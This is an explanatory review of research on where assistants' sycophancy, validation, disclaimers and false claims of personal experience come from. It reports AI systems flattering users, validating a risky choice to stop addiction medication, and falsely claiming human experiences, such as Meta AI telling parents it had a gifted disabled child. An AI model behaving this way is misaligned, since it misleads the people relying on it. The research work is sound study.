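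Even among coherent replies at both stages, validation of people asking open questions rose by 21 to 44 percentage points by the end of SFT, and indirectness rose by 30 to 51. On the r/AmITheAsshole posts, where the human replies are certainly from a forum, even coherent base-model replies were seldom indirect, but about two-thirds or more were indirect after SFT.

This is good evidence against the idea that assistants are gentle because forum users are, since the base models should then have shown most of the habit. The base models sometimes validate, so they learned how from web text, but SFT made validation the usual reply. Part of the increase could come from the change in prompt format, since the later models received the same questions through a chat template. Running the base models with that template, or the finished models without it, would show how much.

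After mid-training on step-by-step reasoning, 77% of SmolLM3's replies to open questions were indirect but only 16% were validating, below the human rate. SFT then raised validation to 80%. The mid-trained model wrote out its reasoning as part of the reply, which may have affected the judge, but the result suggests that indirectness and validation may have different sources.

Of the traits in ELEPHANT, accepting the asker's framing most plausibly comes from web text, where people who answer a question usually answer it as asked. People accepted the framing in 63% of replies to open questions. Base models, which haven't been trained to act as assistants, did so in 80% to 86%, and SFT added at most 12 percentage points.

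Reddit's verdicts seem to have had little influence on the models. Yang and colleagues asked for only a verdict on posts where the board had ruled against the poster. Olmo 3's base model cleared the poster in 99.7% of cases and SmolLM3's in 0.2%, because each repeated one label whatever the post said. After SFT, all three models cleared the poster in 82% to 95% of cases, and Tülu 3 cleared both sides of nearly every paired quarrel.

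### SFT or preference training

Researchers have usually blamed preference training for sycophancy, on the theory that raters reward flattery. Cheng and colleagues found some support for this in three preference datasets. Among replies to requests for advice, 38% of the preferred ones were validating and 58% were indirect, compared with 33% and 54% of the rejected ones.

Yang and colleagues argue that the main cause comes before preference training. They tested three models on ELEPHANT and two other tests: one of whether models side with a user's stated opinions, and one of whether they abandon correct answers under pressure. In all nine comparisons, the model after SFT already had at least 92% of the sycophancy score it had after preference training. Preference training raised the score in only four, by 4.2 points on average.

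Changes on the r/AmITheAsshole posts were larger than that average suggests. In Olmo 3, preference training raised validation from 74% to 88% and indirectness from 66% to 84%. In Tülu 3, it raised indirectness by 16 points, while validation fell slightly. The size of its effect on advice can therefore vary widely between models, presumably depending on the rankings.

Yang and colleagues also point out that much of the SFT data was written by other language models that had already been through preference training. Raters' preference for sympathy could have shaped a commercial assistant, and Olmo 3 could then have learned to sympathize from that assistant's answers. The open models' data can't rule this out.

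### Scoring Reddit for sycophancy

To find out which data might teach sycophancy, Yang and colleagues scored samples from every available training source on a sycophancy direction. They set zero at the average for all the training data they had sampled. They also scored replies from Stanford Human Preferences, the collection of upvoted and less upvoted Reddit replies, which was not among the sources they had sampled. These are some of the scores for Olmo 3:

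| Text | Used in | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| Math word problems about invented people, written by a model | SFT | +0.168 |
| Python exercises of the same kind | SFT | +0.164 |
| All preference data, chosen replies | Preference training | +0.066 |
| All SFT data | SFT | +0.052 |
| WildChat (users' conversations with ChatGPT) | SFT | +0.041 |
| Open Assistant (chats that people wrote) | SFT | −0.016 |
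| Common Crawl web pages | Pretraining | −0.081 |
| Wikipedia | Pretraining | −0.096 |
| Reddit To Flashcards | Mid-training | −0.104 |
| Reddit replies with more upvotes | Comparison only | −0.155 |
| Reddit replies with fewer upvotes | Comparison only | −0.165 |

Reddit replies also scored far below the SFT data in the other two models. Upvoted replies averaged −0.114 in SmolLM3 and −0.142 in Tülu 3. Reddit To Flashcards had the lowest score of the 54 sources that Yang and colleagues examined for Olmo 3, slightly below a web crawl of scientific and technical pages, which scored −0.102. One would expect a low score, because the dataset consists of multiple-choice questions with all the conversation removed.

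Taken at face value, the table clears Reddit. But there are several reasons to doubt that the direction measures what its name suggests.

By this measure, the most sycophantic text in Olmo 3's training is a set of school mathematics problems. In one typical example, a farmer called Mr. Johnson weighs his cows to check a news report, and the answer begins "To solve this problem, we need to" and contains no flattery. Synthetic problems of the same kind also scored highest for Tülu 3, while a set of summaries scored highest for SmolLM3. Yang and colleagues noticed that high-scoring text tends to have named characters and cheerful words such as "pleased" and "glad". The direction may measure the bright, tidy style of model-written text as well as sycophancy.

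If so, anything people wrote would score low. Yang and colleagues warn that the style of human text shifts its score in this way, and their own table supports them. Open Assistant consists of people playing a helpful assistant, yet it scored below average in Olmo 3 and lowest of all the SFT sets in Tülu 3. A typical reply says that straining a batter is not strictly necessary but gives a smoother result.

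The direction also has limited use as evidence about advice, because they found it using 450 multiple-choice questions in which a user describes a set of beliefs and asks the model to agree or disagree. These questions test sycophancy about opinions, but a reply can comfort a grieving person without agreeing with any opinion.

Finally, adding the direction to the models' activations had uneven effects. On a scale of 0 to 100, it raised the sycophancy of SmolLM3's replies from 23 to 50 and of Tülu 3's from 22 to 42. In Olmo 3, at the layer used for the scores in the table, adding it raised sycophancy only from 27 to 28, although subtracting it lowered sycophancy to 16. The evidence that the measure works is therefore weakest for Olmo 3, the only one of the models whose data includes a named Reddit set.

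Comparing upvoted replies with less popular ones avoids most of the problem of style, since people wrote both. Yang and colleagues sampled 1,000 pairs in which one reply had at least twice the vote score of the other. The more popular reply scored higher on the sycophancy direction in 52% to 53% of pairs, where chance would give 50%. The average gap on that direction was between a quarter and a half of the gap between chosen and rejected answers in the models' own preference data. Reddit's voters may favor sycophancy very slightly, at least about opinions, but training an assistant on their votes would push it toward sycophancy much less than the rankings that developers use now.

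### Other attempts to date sycophancy

Two papers from October 2026 also looked for the stage at which sycophancy begins, and their answers differ from each other and from Yang and colleagues'. Both examine whether a model gives way when a user disagrees, rather than measuring sympathy in advice.

Yao, Parihar and colleagues (2026), in *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models*, tested 13 versions of five models on multiple-choice questions. They noticed that a model may stand firm because it ignores the user or because it was very sure to begin with. To separate these, they measured how far a suggestion moves the model:

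$$\text{push} = \log\frac{p_0(a)}{p_0(x)} - \log\frac{p(a)}{p(x)}$$

Here $a$ is the model's own answer, $x$ is the one the user suggests, and $p_0$ and $p$ are the probabilities before and after the suggestion. Suppose a model gives 30 days a probability of 60% and 21 days a probability of 20%. After the user says "I think the answer is 21 days", the probabilities become 45% and 35%. The model's lead has shrunk from 1.10 to 0.25, a push of 0.85. It still answers 30 days, so a count of changed answers would miss the effect.

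By this measure, every base model already deferred to claims in the question, and deferred more to a professor than to someone described as unreliable. But when the user replied "Are you sure? I don't think that's right", base models mostly kept their answers, while every post-trained model dropped them more often than its base did. Yao and colleagues conclude that deferring to claims in the question originates in pretraining, and giving way to a user's objection in post-training.

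Huang and Cai (2026), in *The Development of Sycophancy in Language Models*, showed 741 versions of 30 models short accounts of moral situations, such as someone putting peanuts in cookies for a friend with a deadly allergy. They wrote the assistant's first verdict themselves, then had the user either object or say something neutral. Most of the models already tended to give in to objections before post-training, and later training increased or decreased this tendency.

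| Study | How the user objects | Base models | Finished models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yang and colleagues | Argues for a wrong answer, sometimes with an invented citation | Gave way in 59% to 78% of cases | Gave way in 43% to 68% |
| Yao and colleagues | Says only that the answer seems wrong | Mostly kept their answers | Gave way more often |
| Huang and Cai | States the opposite moral verdict, or just objects | Usually gave way already | Changed in either direction |

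The disagreement probably comes mostly from differences in method. An invented journal article gives a model something to defer to, which a bare "are you sure?" doesn't. Huang and Cai's models were also defending a verdict they hadn't chosen, which may have made them more likely to abandon it. The choice of models matters too. Huang and Cai found that Apertus, for instance, seldom gave way until it had been through supervised fine-tuning.

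Their result for Olmo 3 is the most useful for tracing the behavior to training data. The model's tendency to abandon a verdict more than doubled within the first 2,000 steps of mid-training, and they link the rise to the instructions and answers added to the data at that point. Reddit To Flashcards was also added then, but a flashcard has no user who objects and no assistant who backs down, so the instruction data is a much more likely cause.

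Huang and Cai also found that the pattern of which questions a model gives way on forms almost entirely during its own post-training. Two assistants built on the same base model could be about equally compliant on average but give way on different questions. So even if a base model picks up some general readiness to agree from web text, that text is little help in predicting when the finished assistant will agree.

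### Forums that want sympathy

So far the forum evidence has come mainly from boards where people are blunt. On other boards, members expect comfort, and an assistant that learned from those boards could well be sympathetic. In *Follow the Rules (or Not)*, Mittal, Kasson and colleagues (2026) studied five subreddits for people recovering from opioid use.

The study collected the communities' norms from three sources: the written rules, the differences between high- and low-scoring comments on 50 posts, and 61 earlier papers on online health communities. Under these norms, members should acknowledge a person's struggle, offer hope and avoid overwhelming someone in distress with information. They should not give prescriptive guidance, such as unrequested advice about doses. Good manners on these boards therefore include validation and, on medical questions, some indirectness.

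The researchers had GPT-4 answer 17,341 posts written before ChatGPT existed. A second model, Llama 3, then judged whether the answers followed the norms.

| Norm | GPT-4 replies that followed it |
|---|---|
| Avoid information overload | 85% |
| Validate the person and normalize their experience | 75% |
| Avoid prescriptive guidance | 65% |
| Offer hope | 60% |
| Match the support to what the person needs | 60% |
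| Point to others with similar experiences | 39% |
| Cite sources | 5% |

GPT-4 was good at following norms that call for kind words, but worse at following those that depend on the person. Clinical experts who read a sample of the replies found that the sympathy was often a brief phrase before a long plan of action. When one person complained about a clinic, GPT-4 called the situation unfortunate and then recommended appealing to the same clinic.

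The experts also found that GPT-4 validated people when it shouldn't have. When someone wanted to stop taking a medication for opioid addiction, GPT-4 answered, "Your feelings of wanting to be off are completely valid", and didn't mention the risk. The experts thought an experienced member of the board should have asked why the person wanted to stop. Elsewhere, GPT-4 hedged about treatment for someone who appeared to need urgent care.

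This looks like a habit of sympathizing with everyone, whereas the boards' convention depends on who is asking. GPT-4 may still have learned from such boards, because the study gives no rates for human members, who surely break their own norms too, and a model may learn a community's phrases more easily than its judgment about when to use them. Scoring the original human replies with the same judge would show whether people do better, and giving the posts to base models would show whether the sympathy is there before SFT.

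### Disclaimers

Disclaimers are also meant to guard against prescriptive guidance. People on forums have opened legal advice with "I am not a lawyer" for decades, so often that the phrase has an abbreviation, IANAL. They usually give the advice anyway. In reply to the tenant with the nail holes, a forum user might write, "IANAL, but that's normal wear and tear and he owes you the money."

An assistant is more likely to end with "consider consulting a local attorney", which refers readers to somebody else, whereas the forum phrase indicates how far to trust the writer. Forum users also write "get a lawyer", but the same advice appears in government leaflets, newspaper columns and law firms' websites, and "ask your doctor" is printed on many medicine packets. The wording alone therefore can't show that an assistant learned it from a forum.

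*A Systematic Analysis of Declining Medical Safety Messaging in Generative AI Models* (Sharma, Alaa and Daneshjou, 2025) tested successive generations of models on 500 medical questions and 1,500 medical images. Disclaimers appeared in about 26% of 2022 models' answers to the questions, but in only about 1% of 2025 models' answers. For the images, the rate fell from about 20% in 2023 to 1% in 2025.

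Forum text is a poor explanation for such a steep fall. Web archives keep old text, so a 2025 model was probably trained on most of the same disclaimers as a 2022 model. Developers did change how they trained models after pretraining, and perhaps how much they trusted the models' answers.

Developers also ask for disclaimers in their written policies. In 2022, DeepMind's rules for Sparrow, a research chatbot, prohibited specific legal advice and required it to suggest a lawyer instead. OpenAI's first Model Spec, a 2024 public statement of how its models should behave, directed them to give information rather than regulated advice on law, medicine and money. Any disclaimer was to be short and to recommend seeing a professional where appropriate. An assistant trained to follow such a policy would write "consult a professional" even if no forum user ever had.

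Company policy therefore explains disclaimers in assistants better than forums do, though it explains why they appeared more directly than why they declined. Developers may have decided to drop them, or raters may have preferred answers without them. Forums could still have supplied some of the phrasing.

Companies can also change an assistant's manner without retraining it, by adding instructions in their own apps. *Social sycophancy differs across access modes of large language models* (2026) gave ELEPHANT's r/AmITheAsshole posts to models through their chat interfaces and through the API, the channel that programmers use. Social sycophancy differed between the two. If the same model answers in both, its training data can't explain the difference. Disclaimers might differ in the same way, so a test of their origin should use the API or, better, an open model.

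Olmo 3 would suit such a test. Researchers could give each published stage the same legal and medical questions, formatted as r/legaladvice posts for the base model, and separately count statements that the writer is not a professional and recommendations to see one. If a habit comes from forums, the base model should already show it at roughly the rate of real commenters. If it comes from company policy, it should become common only in later stages, and in much the same words whatever the question.

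## Claims of personal experience and credentials

Some forum users give readers a reason to trust their answer more, such as "I'm a nurse" or "this worked for me", or less, such as "I am not a lawyer". Quora displays the writer's credential above the answer, and Yahoo Answers let people enter a credential as their source.

A model can learn phrases that claim personal experience or credentials as easily as any others, because the training loss doesn't depend on whether they would be true of the model. If replies about rental deposits in the training data often begin "Former property manager here", the model becomes more likely to begin that way when a question is laid out like a Reddit post about a deposit.

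Claiming personal experience is the clearest case of a forum convention that fails when a machine adopts it. "I managed apartments for nineteen years" can be true when a person posts it, but it is false when a model repeats it. Statements that don't depend on who makes them, such as "Small nail holes are ordinary wear and tear", are just as true from a model as from a lawyer. A more accurate model overclaims less, but greater accuracy can't make its claims of personal experience true.

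An assistant's claim of personal experience can mislead readers even when the advice is good. Suppose four people report that a cleaning method removed a stain, and an assistant adds, "This worked for me too." Readers now count five successes when there were only four. The assistant could have written "people often say this works", which passes on the same information without inventing a case.

Filtering the fine-tuning data doesn't fully prevent false claims of personal experience. LIMA's developers removed first-person Stack Exchange answers, but the model could still produce made-up experiences, presumably because its base model was pretrained on many personal stories.

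### The chatbot with a child at a New York school

In April 2024, a parent asked a private Facebook group in New York City about the city's gifted programs, wanting to hear from anyone whose child was "2e", meaning both academically advanced and disabled. According to 404 Media's *Facebook’s AI Told Parents Group It Has a Gifted, Disabled Child*, the top-ranked comment came from Meta's assistant, Meta AI. It began, "I have a child who is also 2e", then praised the teachers at a particular school and mentioned mixed reviews of another district's programs.

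When group members challenged the reply, the assistant wrote, "I'm just a large language model, I don't have experiences or children", according to an Associated Press report carried by Newsday. The comments later disappeared. In a group near Boston for giving away unwanted items, the assistant offered a used camera and a nearly new air conditioner that "I never ended up using". Meta responded that the technology was new and might not always produce the intended response.

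Discover Magazine called both replies lies. A lie usually requires an intention to deceive, and these reports contain no evidence that Meta wanted its assistant to pose as a parent. But the replies would mislead a parent choosing a school whether or not Meta intended it.

Facebook's rules for the assistant probably made such replies more likely. The assistant joined a group conversation if someone invited it or if a question had gone unanswered for an hour. The offer near Boston came exactly one hour after the post. A request for personal experience may get no replies because nobody who has seen it has the experience, but Facebook's rule had the assistant answer anyway.

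The parent had also asked for people's experiences, "good or bad", and a reply in a parents' group most likely comes from a parent, so the context strongly favored a personal story. The reply ended by recommending that the parent research and visit the schools, which an assistant might recommend in any setting. Neither news report identifies the training text behind the reply. It may not have been forum posts, since parents tell similar stories in blogs and magazines.

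### What a machine could truthfully say

Shortly before ChatGPT appeared, Gros, Li and Yu (2022) measured this problem in *Robots-Dont-Cry*, using about 100 short exchanges from each of nine sources, most of them datasets used to train chatbots. Paid raters read a remark and a reply from "Robot R", then rated from 1 to 5 whether R could truthfully give that reply. Ratings differed only slightly between raters who imagined R as a futuristic humanoid robot and those who imagined it as a chatbot from 2027.

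A reply counted as possible if the mean and the median of its ratings were both at least 3. Ratings of 4, 3, 3, 1 and 1, for example, have a median of 3 but a mean of 2.4, so that reply counted as impossible. These are the results for seven of the sources:

| Source of the replies | Impossible for a machine |
|---|---|
| MultiWOZ (restaurant bookings and similar tasks) | Almost none |
| Empathetic Dialogues (paid workers playing sympathetic listeners) | About 10% |
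| Wizard of Wikipedia (chat based on encyclopedia articles) | About 14% |
| Reddit | About 20% |
| Multi-Session Chat (paid workers getting to know each other in assigned roles) | About 30% |
| Blender (a chatbot trained on Reddit and paid workers' chat) | About a third |
| PersonaChat (sentences describing invented people) | About half |

Traits that a machine can't have were far more common in PersonaChat's invented people, who were written for training chatbots, than in Reddit replies. The gap between Reddit and Multi-Session Chat could be due to chance, since each figure is based on only about 100 replies. Still, hired writers were evidently a major source of chatbots' claims to human traits in that period, so such a claim is weak evidence that a model learned from forums.

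The Reddit figure also doesn't directly apply to forum answers. Gros and colleagues sampled turns of conversation from 100 busy subreddits, not answers to questions, and excluded any turn longer than 220 characters, which would leave out most long personal stories. The rate is probably higher in Quora answers and lower in answers on r/AskHistorians, where moderators remove anecdotes.

Rating instructions may make the problem worse. Raters who are asked only whether a reply is friendly or sensible will probably imagine a person saying it, and a person can reasonably say "that movie made me cry." Preference training on such ratings could reward false claims even if no rater intends it. Gros and colleagues therefore recommended telling raters that the speaker is a machine.

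Telling a model that it is an AI only partly prevented it from making claims that could not be true of a machine. Researchers gave OpenAI's GPT-3 a prompt that described it as an AI assistant, followed by remarks that had drawn low-rated replies in the original data. About 17% of replies from the largest version, which had about 175 billion parameters, still made such claims. A version with about 1 billion parameters did not do noticeably better or worse.

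### A character selected from human text

Newer assistants have made similar claims. *A Taxonomy of Linguistic Expressions That Contribute To Anthropomorphism of Language Technologies* (2025) includes a reply in which Google's Gemini said it experienced qualia (the felt qualities of experience) when eating pizza. *The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026) gives more examples. OpenAI's o3 described running code on its own MacBook Pro. A Claude model managing a vending business told a customer it would deliver products in person, wearing a blazer and tie. Another Claude model, asked why humans crave sugar, referred to "our ancestors".

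People notice and share the strangest replies, so these examples can't show how common such claims are, but they do show that the behavior continued after the chatbots of 2022.

Marks and colleagues at Anthropic attribute such claims to how an assistant's character is formed. In pretraining, a model learns to predict the words of many kinds of people and fictional characters. Later training selects and refines one character, the Assistant. The model builds this character partly from the people in its training data, so it sometimes writes the Assistant's lines as if the Assistant were human.

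In a strict version of this account, fine-tuning works like updating a guess about who is speaking:

$$P(c \mid x, y) = \frac{P(y \mid x, c)\,P(c \mid x)}{\sum_{c'} P(y \mid x, c')\,P(c' \mid x)}$$

Suppose a model is trained on a reply that begins "In my nineteen years as a landlord". Before training on this reply, the model assigns a 90% probability that the writer is an AI program and 10% that the writer is a human expert. If an AI program would write that phrase once in 10,000 replies and a human expert once in 100, the probability of a human expert rises to 92%.

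A model trained on many such replies might then claim a human past on other subjects too, or it might learn that the Assistant is an AI that lies. Marks and colleagues raise the second possibility when they suggest that training an assistant to falsely deny knowing its developer's hidden instructions could make it more willing to lie in general. They consider the strict version somewhat too strong for the evidence, and they did not test it on forum answers.

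They mention web forums only as an example of pretraining text, noting that a model must simulate the participants to predict a forum discussion. They do not say that the Assistant is based on people who answer questions there. Their account would still work if the human traits came from novels. They also name earlier AI assistants as a likely source of emotional language.

Developers also make assistants more humanlike on purpose. *The persona selection model*, Anthropic's summary of the longer paper, acknowledges that the company trains Claude to be conversational and warm. Such training could encourage claims of human experience even if no training example contains such a claim.

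### Which roles lie near the assistant

Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026), in *The Assistant Axis*, looked inside three open models for the characters that most resemble the default assistant. They had each model answer the same 240 questions in 275 roles, such as editor, jester and ghost, and averaged its activations for each role. They then calculated

$$v = \bar{h}_{\text{default}} - \frac{1}{n}\sum_{r=1}^{n}\bar{h}_r$$

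The Assistant Axis, $v$, comes from the same kind of subtraction as a trait direction. The first term is the average activation when the model answers as itself, and the second is the average over the $n$ roles it played fully.

"Generalist" was among the five roles most similar to the default assistant in all three models. "Interpreter" and "synthesizer" were each among the top five in two models. Roles such as fool, zealot and narcissist were among the least similar in two of the models.

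Lu and colleagues tested whether the axis exists before a model becomes an assistant. They took it from finished versions of Google's Gemma 2 and Meta's Llama 3.1 and added it to the activations of their base models, which then completed openings such as "My job is to". The completions more often described supportive professionals, including therapists and consultants, and less often described a religious purpose than they did without the axis. Lu and colleagues conclude that the assistant mainly inherits helpful human characters from pretraining and acquires other associations, such as being an AI, later.

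They do not name forum answerers among these characters. The list of nearest roles for Qwen 3, a model from Alibaba, includes "moderator", but the word could also mean someone who runs a panel discussion. Therapists and consultants also appear in books, in newspapers and on company websites, so their closeness to the assistant is not evidence for or against an origin in forums.

In another experiment, which bears more directly on false credentials, the researchers told the models to play 50 roles close to the assistant, such as lawyer or debugger, and asked questions like "What is your name?" Qwen normally gave its real name and maker. When the researchers pushed its activations away from the assistant end of the axis, the "debugger" became Alex Carter, "a seasoned software developer and debugger with over a decade of experience". An "economist" said it was born in São Paulo.

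Llama 3.3 took on human and nonhuman identities about equally often, while Gemma took on nonhuman ones more often. Because the prompts asked for a role, the experiment can't show how often a model would invent a career unprompted. But it suggests that models can still invent a life story after post-training, which only partly suppresses this ability.

Ordinary conversation can also move a model along the axis. Coding questions and practical how-to requests kept the models near their default, while emotional disclosures and questions about the model's own nature moved them away. A model may therefore be less likely to invent a past when asked about a rental deposit than in a conversation about loneliness. Lu and colleagues did not count such inventions, but one of their examples is similar. Llama told a simulated user who was growing attached to it, "I've never interacted with anyone like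 you before", though it had no record of its other conversations to compare.

### Whether users want a human voice

If users preferred assistants that sound human, preference training could encourage these claims. Cheng, Yu and Jurafsky (2025), in *HUMT DUMT*, tested this with a measure of humanlike tone called HumT:

$$T(s) = \log\frac{P(\text{He said } s) + P(\text{She said } s)}{P(\text{It said } s)}$$

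GPT-2 computes the probabilities for the first 300 characters of a text $s$. "Hello!" scores high because it is more likely to follow "she said" than "it said", while computer code scores low.

Cheng and colleagues applied the measure to more than 400,000 examples, including five datasets that record which of two replies was preferred. People chose the preferred reply in four of the datasets, and a language model chose it in the fifth. In all five, the preferred replies sounded less human on average, though greetings were an exception. The differences were small, about 4% in the dataset with the largest gap. In one example, a user asked "how old are you?" and preferred the reply in which the assistant said it was an AI to the one in which it said "i am 30 years old".

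A direct test was less conclusive. The researchers trained a version of Llama 3 to sound less human and had people compare its replies with the original's. People preferred the new version 40% of the time and the original 36%, a difference that could be due to chance. Some liked the original's friendliness, while others objected to a machine apologizing or pretending to care.

One of the five datasets, Stanford Human Preferences, consists of Reddit votes. Reddit voters also tended to favor replies that sounded less like a particular person, so training on their votes seems unlikely to make an assistant sound more human. However, the dataset's subreddits were chosen because replies there depend less on personal experience. HumT also measures only tone, so it can't distinguish a real nurse's reply from one that falsely claims to come from a nurse.

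Cheng and colleagues also found that assistants' replies sound more human than general web text, which they attribute to training after pretraining. That fits the evidence that validation becomes common during supervised fine-tuning (SFT). But most pages in their web sample aren't replies to anyone. Replies that people wrote to the same prompts sounded more human than the assistants' did, so the low average for web pages does not rule out forum replies as a source of the tone.
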